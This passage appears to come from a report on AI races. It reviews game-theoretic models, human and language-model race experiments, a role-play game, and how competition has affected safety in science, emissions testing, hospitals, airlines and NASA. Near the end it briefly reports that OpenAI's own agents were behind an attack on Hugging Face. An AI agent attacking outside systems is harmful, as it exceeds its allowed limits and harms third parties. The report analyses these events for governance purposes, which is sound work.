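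Trust in this model is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, meaning that the rival would stop once it knew the firm had stopped. In the same example, if news of a stop takes two time units to arrive on average, the formulas imply that two rational firms can both stop at an agreed date when each thinks the other is at least 9 percent likely to be rational. Stopping first, without knowing whether the other has stopped, makes sense only above 17 percent. Both thresholds are low because stopping together is worth over eight times as much as racing in this example, so they don't show how much trust real developers would need. But the gap between them suggests that developers may find it easier to agree on a date than to wait for one of them to go first.

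A firm's own behaviour can affect this trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible, and so make the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, this belief would come true if both sides held it, although both would be better off if they believed the opposite. Their theorem doesn't show how firms that already expect a race could come to expect restraint.

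### What changes with more than two developers?

Some of the reasoning extends to larger groups. In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms can see immediately when another stops, there is a level of capability beyond which the last active firm would choose to stop. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can stop without fear that the last one will carry on, and the same logic works backwards through any number of firms. However, every firm has to be rational and know that the others are.

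Rivals are less likely to slow down together voluntarily as their number grows, because a single unwilling developer could be enough to restart the race. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to slow down, the chance that all are willing is 81 percent for two developers but only 59 percent for five.

Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to move at a common pace. In the three-lab example, a racing lab would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083, while labs acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. At the pace that is best for all of them, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.0025, so each lab would gain by speeding up.

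Gan is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh mainly because the labs in Gan's model choose their research effort once and never change it, so a lab that breaks the pledge faces no retaliation. Gan's conclusion fits a pledge that nobody monitors, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits one that rivals can watch closely. No one has yet shown that the threat of retaliation would keep several real developers to a common pace.

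### Who knows where the safety line is?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly how dangerous the technology is and where the safety line lies. Real developers don't, as the inconclusive tests of Astra showed. A developer might continue at full speed because it thought it was still below the line, while its rival saw a breach. Under a grim trigger, that one misunderstanding would start a permanent race. A workable truce would need an agreed measure of safety, and probably a milder first response to an apparent breach than racing forever.

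The firms also lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. It would be harder if a disaster could hurt many people but leave the firms in business.

The speed of safety research, *g*, is fixed in the model, but developers can influence it, for instance by moving staff into safety work during a pause. If slowing down speeds up safety work, pacing is more attractive than it is in the model. But slowing AI development could also slow safety research, making a pause less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument for racing in which safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research. Gan examines the limiting case, in which safety researchers learn nothing during a delay. In the calibrated example, each extra month then only prolongs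 the danger, and the labs would not slow down even under a common rule.

Better safety research may also reduce risk less if the labs keep racing. In Gan's example, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their original pace. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

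## What do people do when they play an AI race?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models respond to each other in whatever way earns them most. Real people may retaliate out of anger, take risks because others do, or stay careful even when carelessness would benefit them. Laboratory races and role-play exercises give some idea of how people behave.

### A race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player represented a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". The instructions described a technological race without mentioning AI.

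In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Whatever the rival chose, Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more than Safe and reduced the rival's score by 0.4 points.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 percent risk.

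If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, the races with a maximum setback risk of 60 or 90 percent would be assurance games. Against a rival who was always safe, a safe player could expect 59 points, while an unsafe one could expect 49 points at the 60 percent maximum and 12 at the 90 percent maximum. But players could also choose Unsafe just once, which was enough to beat an always-safe rival in a nine-round race. At the 60 percent maximum, that one choice carried a setback risk of less than 7 percent and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 103. At the 90 percent maximum, it raised them to about 99. Trust alone could not protect a safe player, because a rival could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice.

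### Neither prediction held

The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference, and neither did players' general attitudes to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han measured those attitudes before the race by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points.

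After seeing players behave differently from the original model, Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Players from South Africa | When they played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% | November 2024 to July 2025 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% | June and July 2024 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% | August to October 2024 |

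Players took more risks in the added version, but the difference was only just statistically significant. It was no longer significant after adjusting for partners' influence on each other and for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The three versions also ran in different months and drew different mixes of nationalities, so the comparison between risk levels is weaker than if the researchers had assigned people to versions at random.

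The setback rule might explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference, though nobody has tested this. Only winners could suffer a setback, so raising the maximum risk made winning less attractive but gave players who expected to lose no reason to be careful. At the 90 percent maximum, players could even do better by losing. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 points each. A player who chose Safe in the first round and Unsafe in every later one would finish half a step behind an always-unsafe rival, avoid the setback and keep 16.6 points on average.

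### How players reacted to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han also used logistic regression to look for patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made after the first round. This method estimates how the odds of a choice change with each factor when the others stay the same. The odds of a choice are the probability that a player makes it divided by the probability that they don't.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.83 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (a coefficient of 0.607). This would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.7 for the odds ratio.

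The association was weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout the race. The coefficient was 0.282, or 1.33 times the odds, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to a rival's last move may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, though those differences could have started with one player reacting to the other in the first few rounds.

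The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, *p* = 0.048), but this result was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again.

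This reversal may be misleading. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who like to choose Unsafe tend to end up in the lead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that such an effect comes from fear of losing, but it could have another cause. A player who is behind will probably lose, and losers in this game aren't penalized for choosing Unsafe, so that player has less reason to avoid it.

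Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also had about 24 percent higher odds of choosing it later (a coefficient of 0.217). This result, too, was not statistically significant in the fullest version of the analysis.

Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these coefficients measures cause and effect. A player's choice in the sixth round depends on everything that happened in the first five, and the researchers did not control those moves. They also built a simple evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. The model roughly reproduced the differences between the risk levels, but they chose its strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match is not an independent test.

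The experiment also cannot show whether, or by how much, competition increased Unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. It did not test whether people would endanger others to win, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### Do people take more risks when competition increases?

An earlier experiment, *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), did vary the amount of competition. In it, 192 Norwegian students played 15 rounds of a tournament in which taking risks was always a mistake. Each student started each round with 100 units and could bet any number of them on a lottery, which had an 80 percent chance of losing the bet and a 20 percent chance of returning four times the amount (or ten times, in one version). The student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

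Students could do no better than to bet nothing. A student who bet nothing could lose only to someone whose bet paid off, or in a tie-breaking draw. In a group of four, a student who bet less than the other three had at least a 51 percent chance of winning the prize, while the lottery paid out only 20 percent of the time.

| Version | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% |
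| Four players | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four players, told the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% |
| Four players, told the winner's total, lottery pays ten times the bet | 52.1 | 18% |

Students bet about twice as much with three rivals as with one. But Eriksen and Kvaløy also doubled the prize in the groups of four to keep average earnings the same, so the larger prize could account for part of the difference.

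Telling students the winner's total after each round raised the average bet from 36.7 to 50.5, with the same prize and number of players. After a round with a high winning total, the other students also bet more in the next. The totals could mislead because students saw the gambles that succeeded but not how many had failed. AI developers may be similarly misled if they see a rival's successful launch but never hear about the accident the rival narrowly avoided.

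Unlike the developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who cut safety because it improves their chances of winning, the students were not acting on a sound calculation. If people also take risks that don't help them win, such models could underestimate the danger of a race. Some students did learn, though. In the most competitive versions, the share who bet nothing rose from about 10 percent in the first round to just over 30 percent in the last.

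People follow the theory more closely in some other tournaments. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) reports a two-person laboratory contest in which most participants behaved roughly as the paper's model predicted. In the model, risk-taking depends on the size of the leader's advantage and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If the gambles always succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its position by copying the other player's choice. AI developers that use similar methods may be in this situation, and a leader might then take a risk only because a rival has taken it. Fernández Domingos and Han's race doesn't show whether people behave this way, because an Unsafe choice in that race always brought the same progress.

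Few experiments have reproduced a technological race over many rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han mention one, Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment, in which players competed repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology. They say such experiments have rarely combined faster progress with risk that accumulates the more players take it.

Individuals made the decisions in all of these experiments, whereas companies usually decide in groups. Deciding in groups might not make companies more cautious. *Risk taking in diverse groups* (Nieboer, 2013) found that groups who discussed a decision face to face took significantly more risk than individuals given the same task.

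### Can language models stand in for people?

Experiments would be much cheaper if language models could replace human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same race.

In a first check of whether a model could follow the game, a small one called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. A model that can answer questions about the rules can therefore still lose track of who is ahead. Its moves will look normal, but each mistake can affect the rest of the race.

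Pham and colleagues then compared seven other models with 340 of the human players. People chose Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe rate of 54 percent was the closest to the human rate, but its choices depended on different information. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each population's choices and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of that reliance for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 percent, but its Unsafe rate was only 22 percent. The 48 percent figure for people is uncertain, because the statistical model predicted their choices only slightly better than chance.

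The language models also behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. An experiment that used copies of one model would therefore miss most of the variety in human play, including the few reckless players who might set off a race.

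The models' play also depended heavily on the attitude to risk that researchers told them to adopt. Telling a model to be as risk-seeking as possible, instead of as cautious as possible, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so a researcher could get nearly any result from some models by changing the instruction. People's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played.

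The comprehension test covered only one small model, so it doesn't show that stronger models misunderstand the game. The models' uniform behavior and sensitivity to instructions are better reasons not to substitute them for people. They may still help researchers find confusing instructions before a study with human participants.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time at all three sizes. These results can't settle theorists' disagreement about whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

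### Acting out a race between companies and states

In laboratory games, players can choose only from the options a researcher gives them, whereas role-play lets them invent their own. Armies have used role-play to teach strategy since the late 18th century, when Prussia developed the first wargames. Businesses and hospitals later adopted similar exercises, but *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) found that researchers had not yet used them to study the future of AI.

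*Intelligence Rising*, a game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design, usually has 8 to 12 players, most often in teams of two or three. In its basic form, two teams represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between branches of AI and takes up to two other actions of its choice, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others will do, and a facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI".

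Many players knew the subject well. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified 12 recurring patterns, including the tendency of technology companies to race each other. Several of the others involve actions that the formal models leave out:

- Spying was widespread, and the theft of trained models or research secrets was one of the most common events.
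- Companies usually sided with their own governments, which divided the players into an American bloc and a Chinese one.
- The bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying radically transformative AI.
- Teams seldom cooperated unless a government imposed it, for instance by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even after teams had agreed to slow down, deception was common.

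Theft could change the conclusions of the formal models. A developer that expects a rival to steal its work has less to gain from a lead, which might reduce the pressure to hurry. But theft also narrows the gap between rivals, and in several of the models close races are the most dangerous. Theft could also undermine a joint pause, because a developer can catch up by stealing without visibly speeding up its own research. The threat of military force makes winning more dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this as a reason not to race.

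The games show that informed people consider these moves plausible. They are much weaker evidence of how often real companies or governments would make such moves, partly because the rules encourage some of them. Each team has a score for "cyber power" and can keep its actions secret, so spying is an obvious move. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, but they were all advancing along the same predetermined path of inventions.

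The facilitators had even more influence, because they decided whether an improvised action succeeded and how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. If a facilitator believes that rushed systems are dangerous, a team that rushes is more likely to cause a disaster in the game. The players then learn about the facilitator's beliefs rather than about AI.

The facilitators also compared notes regularly, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They say running the games made them much more worried about a race leading to war, but that may be partly because they kept seeing the consequences of their own assumptions. The game is mainly meant to teach people about the risks of AI, so a dramatic disaster may make a session a better lesson but less reliable evidence.

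Future organisers could make the results more reliable by writing down in advance how they will judge common actions, having outsiders run the sessions, and asking people who don't know the purpose of the study to classify what happened. They could also add an inspection agency to half the games, chosen at random, and count how many agreements survive. But even a study that included all 43 games would have had only about 21 in each group, enough to detect a large effect but probably not a moderate one.

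### An experiment to test monitoring and promises

Researchers could test an intervention with many more groups in a laboratory race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest studying transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. Monitoring is a good place to start, because Fudenberg and Koh's models predict that rivals can sometimes sustain restraint only if they quickly discover when one of them breaks it.

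The experiment could keep the steps and the uncertain ending of the original race but replace private risk with shared risk. Every Unsafe choice by either player would raise the chance of a disaster that wiped out both players' earnings and cancelled a donation to charity, so a losing player could no longer take risks without consequence. The donation would represent the public, who can be harmed without taking part in the race.

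Researchers would randomly assign pairs of players to four conditions and run all four on the same days. Half the pairs would see each other's choices after every round, and the other half would see them three rounds late. Within each half, randomly selected pairs could promise each other before the race to choose Safe. If promises reduced risk only when players could quickly check them, that would be evidence that a voluntary pledge between developers needs monitoring to work.

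Each person in a fifth group would play alone, trying to reach a fixed number of steps. The researchers would set the target so that careful play won the prize about as often as it does against a careful rival. Comparing this group with the pairs would show how much more risk people take when they have a rival, which the original experiment could not measure.

Two further changes would test whether Fernández Domingos and Han's exploratory findings are causal. In some pairs, a randomly chosen player would start one step ahead, so that being in the lead did not depend on having taken risks. In others, the computer would replace one choice in ten with a random one, and players would know that this could happen but not when. The researchers could then compare the next choices of players who saw their rival make a random Unsafe move with those of players who saw a random Safe move.

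The main outcome measure should be the risk of disaster that each pair's choices created, because whether a disaster happened would depend partly on luck. Before each round, players would predict their rival's next move and earn a small bonus if they were right. A player who chooses Unsafe while expecting the rival to do the same may only be protecting themselves, and better monitoring could change their mind. One who chooses it while expecting the rival to be careful is exploiting that care, and would probably need a penalty or a smaller prize to stop.

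The experiment would have to be larger than the original, in which players' rates of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If partners behave very similarly, researchers would need about 90 pairs in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions, and about 360 pairs to detect a 5-point difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had 49 to 70 pairs at each level of risk.

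If monitoring worked among online volunteers, the next step would be to repeat the experiment with teams that discuss each move, and then with people who help decide when AI companies release models. The stakes would still be tiny compared with those of a real release, but comparing the professionals' results with the volunteers' would show how far researchers can rely on the cheaper experiments with volunteers.

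## What did competition do to safety in other fields?

Volunteers in a laboratory race risk a few pounds at most. Scientists, mechanics, hospitals and airlines have competed for years with careers, businesses and sometimes lives at stake, and researchers can study the records. Competition made work worse in some of these fields but not in others, and the differences between them give some idea of what to expect in AI.

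### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, to test whether competition lowers the quality of the work. Every structure in the archive has objective scores, including resolution, which measures how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

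Hill and Stein could not observe how many rivals each team feared, so they estimated each structure's potential, meaning how heavily other scientists were likely to cite it. They expected structures with high potential to attract more rivals. The estimates used facts a team would know before starting, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Their sample contained 20,434 structures that nobody had solved before.

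They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams. University and company laboratories finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. On a bell curve, that is like dropping from the middle to about the 24th percentile.

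Differences in difficulty probably explain only a small part of the quality gap between structures of important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, the gap shrank by only about 10 percent. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remained between structures solved under the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't be the whole explanation.

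The most convincing check compares structural-genomics groups with other laboratories. The groups' publicly funded scientists try to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about being first. Only 19 percent of their structures have an accompanying paper, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If difficulty explained the quality gap, the gap should be just as large in these groups, but it was about 0.26 standard deviations in them and about 0.65 elsewhere. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, roughly 0.4, to competition.

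They also ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. For some, another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and for others there was probably no rival. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. They scored only 3.4 percent lower on a list of quality checks, but 5 to 10 percent lower on the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found a similar pattern in most of the other fields it covered.

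Scientists cut quality even though the penalty for coming second was moderate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates that teams that lose a race receive 21 percent fewer citations, and a 2023 draft of the paper states that these contests are not winner-take-all.

Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again, usually from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. A delay that long might slow the development of a drug but is unlikely to cause an accident, whereas a faulty AI system could do lasting harm in much less time.

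### Garages that compete to pass polluting cars

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. The garages have a reason to be lenient, because most also sell repairs and drivers whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to come back the following year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to find out whether local competition made garages more lenient.

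Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighbourhood. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival led to passes for a little over 1 percent of the cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 undeserved passes in four years.

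Garages close together might have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as mechanics teaching each other tricks. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at garages that organisations such as police departments and utilities ran to test only their own vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby.

A change in the testing rules offered another way to test whether competition encouraged cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes, but the car's self-checks then need time to run again. Cars from before the 2001 model year could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one, which made cheating harder on the newer cars. Each rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on that of newer ones.

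New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few loyal customers, and they couldn't attract more with a discount because the state fixed the price of a test. A newcomer may therefore be the first to lower its standards, and established firms may follow to keep their customers.

Bennett and colleagues warn that their results can't prove causation because garages choose where to open, but their checks make other explanations hard to defend. The leniency persisted despite enforcement. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

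### Why competition helped English hospitals once and harmed them before

In 2006 the English government gave patients a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains. Hospitals with many others nearby suddenly had to compete for patients, while isolated hospitals were hardly affected. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared how outcomes changed at the two kinds of hospital. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that happened everywhere at once, such as one due to a better drug.

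Patients became less likely to die where hospitals had more competition, and their treatment cost no more. The American Economic Association (2016), which published the study, summarized the result as showing that a lack of competition can be deadly. The method assumes that death rates in areas with more and less competition would otherwise have changed in parallel. If city hospitals were already improving faster than rural ones, the study would overstate the benefit of competition.

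Competition apparently had the opposite effect in the 1990s. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper studied the internal market that the government created that decade, in which hospitals competed for contracts from the bodies that paid for care. They compared places and periods with different levels of competition, and found that more competition appeared to go with higher death rates after heart attacks.

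The way prices were set may explain the reversal. Before 2006, local agencies negotiated prices with hospitals. A hospital could win a contract by charging less, which gave it a reason to spend less on care that the agency couldn't easily measure. Once the price was the same everywhere, hospitals had to attract patients in some other way, and better care was an obvious choice. However, the later reform also let patients choose their hospital, so comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of fixed prices.

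Fixing prices isn't enough to make competition improve safety, because firms then compete on whatever else their customers value. Hospital patients want to survive, so hospitals competed by keeping more of them alive. New York's garages competed by letting polluting cars pass emissions tests, since their customers were the cars' owners and not the people who breathe the fumes.

### Airlines after deregulation

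The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed most of the American government's controls on airlines' routes and fares. Critics feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance and training to survive a price war. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found that the accident rate had continued to fall. Aircraft and navigation were improving over the same period, so competition may have slowed the fall in accidents, but it didn't reverse it.

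In an earlier paper, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, and the pattern was clearest among smaller carriers. Competition could therefore endanger passengers on a struggling airline even while the industry becomes safer. But low profits may not have caused the accidents, because poor management could make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe.

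Two features of the industry probably limited the harm. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation safety, kept its powers after 1978, so airlines could cut fares but still had to follow maintenance rules. Crashes are also public, and investigators usually find the cause, so an airline with a bad record risks losing passengers to its rivals.

Research on corporate misconduct suggests that this second mechanism operates more widely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that broke the rules went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. Customers can punish a careless firm only if they learn what it did and can switch to another firm.

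### When competition harms quality

The table sets out the five cases. The entries on what buyers rewarded and how easily they could trace a failure are partly judgements.

| Setting | Quality under more competition | What buyers rewarded | Could they trace a failure? | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Lower | Being first | Yes, from public scores | None |
| Emissions tests | Lower | Leniency | Rarely | Fixed |
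| English hospitals, 1990s | Lower | Low prices, probably | With difficulty | Negotiated |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Higher | Better care | Partly | Fixed |
| US airlines after 1978 | No visible decline | Low fares and safety | Usually | Free |

Competition seems to improve safety when buyers can recognise safe work and would themselves be harmed by unsafe work, and to reduce it otherwise.

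Making quality visible may not stop people from rushing if they gain more by being first. Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone could look up the structures' quality scores. Publishing safety scores for AI models might therefore do little to slow a race unless customers or regulators penalize developers for bad scores.

Tracing failures matters because a firm has less to fear from an accident that nobody can connect to it. Investigators can trace a plane crash to one airline, but air pollution from cars is hard to trace to one source because the exhaust from thousands of them mixes together.

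How prices affect safety depends on the other conditions. Fixed prices seem to have helped patients but probably encouraged garages to cheat, and letting airlines set their own fares did no obvious harm where a regulator enforced minimum standards. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, and none involved a technology that might cause a global catastrophe.

Attitudes within firms may matter too. In Thanassoulis's (2022) theoretical model, a market with many small competitors isn't vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising, or if the unethical choice provokes an emotional response. That fits Baum's view that changing what developers want can work alongside outside rules.

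### How organisations get used to danger

Economists usually treat a firm as a single decision-maker that weighs safety against profit. Sociologists who look inside organisations have found that an organisation can become less careful without anyone deciding that it should.

The best-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold weather, and hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

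The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying documents and interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that the serious mistakes had begun years earlier. Many people had concluded instead that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

According to the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the O-rings. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they investigated and concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety. The shuttle flew again without an accident, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and raised the limit again. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because nothing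 terrible has followed.

A run of successes can be poor evidence of safety. Space shuttles had flown 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every flight had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38 percent.

Schedule pressure made the process harder to stop. NASA had promised frequent, affordable flights and depended on Congress for money, so an engineer who wanted a delay had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally engineers would have to prove that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, this pressure had become part of how people at NASA thought about their work, so they didn't feel they were trading safety for speed.

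Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* disaster covers a single case, which she reconstructed after the outcome was known. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 gives it some support, because NASA had again grown used to a known fault, in this case foam breaking off the fuel tank during launch. Both cases are better evidence about deadlines and budgets than about rivals, but they are relevant to AI races because rivals can create deadlines.

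### Organisations that stay careful

Other researchers asked why some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They called these high-reliability organisations.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how carrier crews launch and land aircraft on a crowded deck while new sailors constantly replace experienced ones. Crews train continuously, and several people watch for the same mistake. Even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see a danger. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later emphasised that such organisations treat small errors as warnings and reward people for reporting them. By contrast, Vaughan found that at NASA each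 survivable problem made the next one seem more acceptable.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimistic view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The military had an excellent public record, but Sagan found many near-accidents and officials with reasons to hide or play down mistakes. An organisation can therefore look highly reliable partly because outsiders don't hear about its failures. The Berkeley researchers had also chosen organisations known for their good records, and without a comparison group they couldn't tell which practices were responsible for those records.

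The two sides agree more than they seem to. Vaughan doesn't claim that every organisation must drift into danger, and the Berkeley researchers never claimed that reliability is easy or cheap. They differ mainly over how far good practices can withstand pressure to produce. High-reliability research offers limited reassurance that those practices would hold up in a race, because an aircraft carrier can suspend flights during an exercise, and air traffic controllers can delay an aircraft, without losing business to a competitor.

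### How AI compares

There is good evidence that buyers can't judge some of the most important safety properties of AI, since even specialist testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that an AI accident can harm outsiders. In both respects AI is more like emissions testing than hospital care. But few customers want a dangerous model the way some drivers want their cars to pass a test they should fail. Customers may want a model that refuses fewer requests, and it is a matter of judgement how far developers would weaken safeguards to please them.

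Nobody knows how much an AI developer gains by being first, since latecomers such as DeepSeek sometimes catch up quickly. But structural biologists hurried to avoid a moderate loss of citations, so developers might hurry to avoid a moderate loss of customers or investment, although companies may respond differently from scientists.

Some AI failures are easy to trace, as when OpenAI's own agents turned out to be behind the attack on Hugging Face. A harm would be harder to trace if it built up slowly or involved a model that strangers had copied and modified. Any estimate of how much AI harm will be untraceable is also a judgement, and it could change as investigators improve their methods.

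AI developers, like airlines, set their own prices. The airline record suggests that enforceable safety standards can protect people without price controls, although the hospital studies might seem to favour fixing prices. As of the end of November 2026, the United States had no AI law comparable to its aviation rules. Nobody has tested whether Rose's finding carries over to AI, but if it does, regulators should watch financially weak developers especially closely.

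The garages are a closer parallel to AI auditing, because they were inspectors themselves. Amodei's proposals would allow licensed outside organisations to test models. If developers could choose and pay their own testers, a strict tester might lose clients to a lenient one, and a new firm trying to win its first contracts might be the most lenient. A regulator could reduce the temptation to be lenient by assigning testers to developers or by paying testers from a common fund. It could also use tests that are hard to manipulate, since competition barely affected the newer cars.

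It is too early to say whether AI developers are normalising deviance. If no disaster follows the release of Astra, OpenAI's staff could come to see inconclusive tests as a normal part of a release, much as NASA's engineers came to see damaged seals as normal. Or they could treat the episode as a warning and improve the tests. Researchers with access to internal records could find out which happened by comparing the written release standards for successive models and checking whether OpenAI released a later model despite results that would have stopped an earlier release.

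## Which penalties and rewards would make safety pay?

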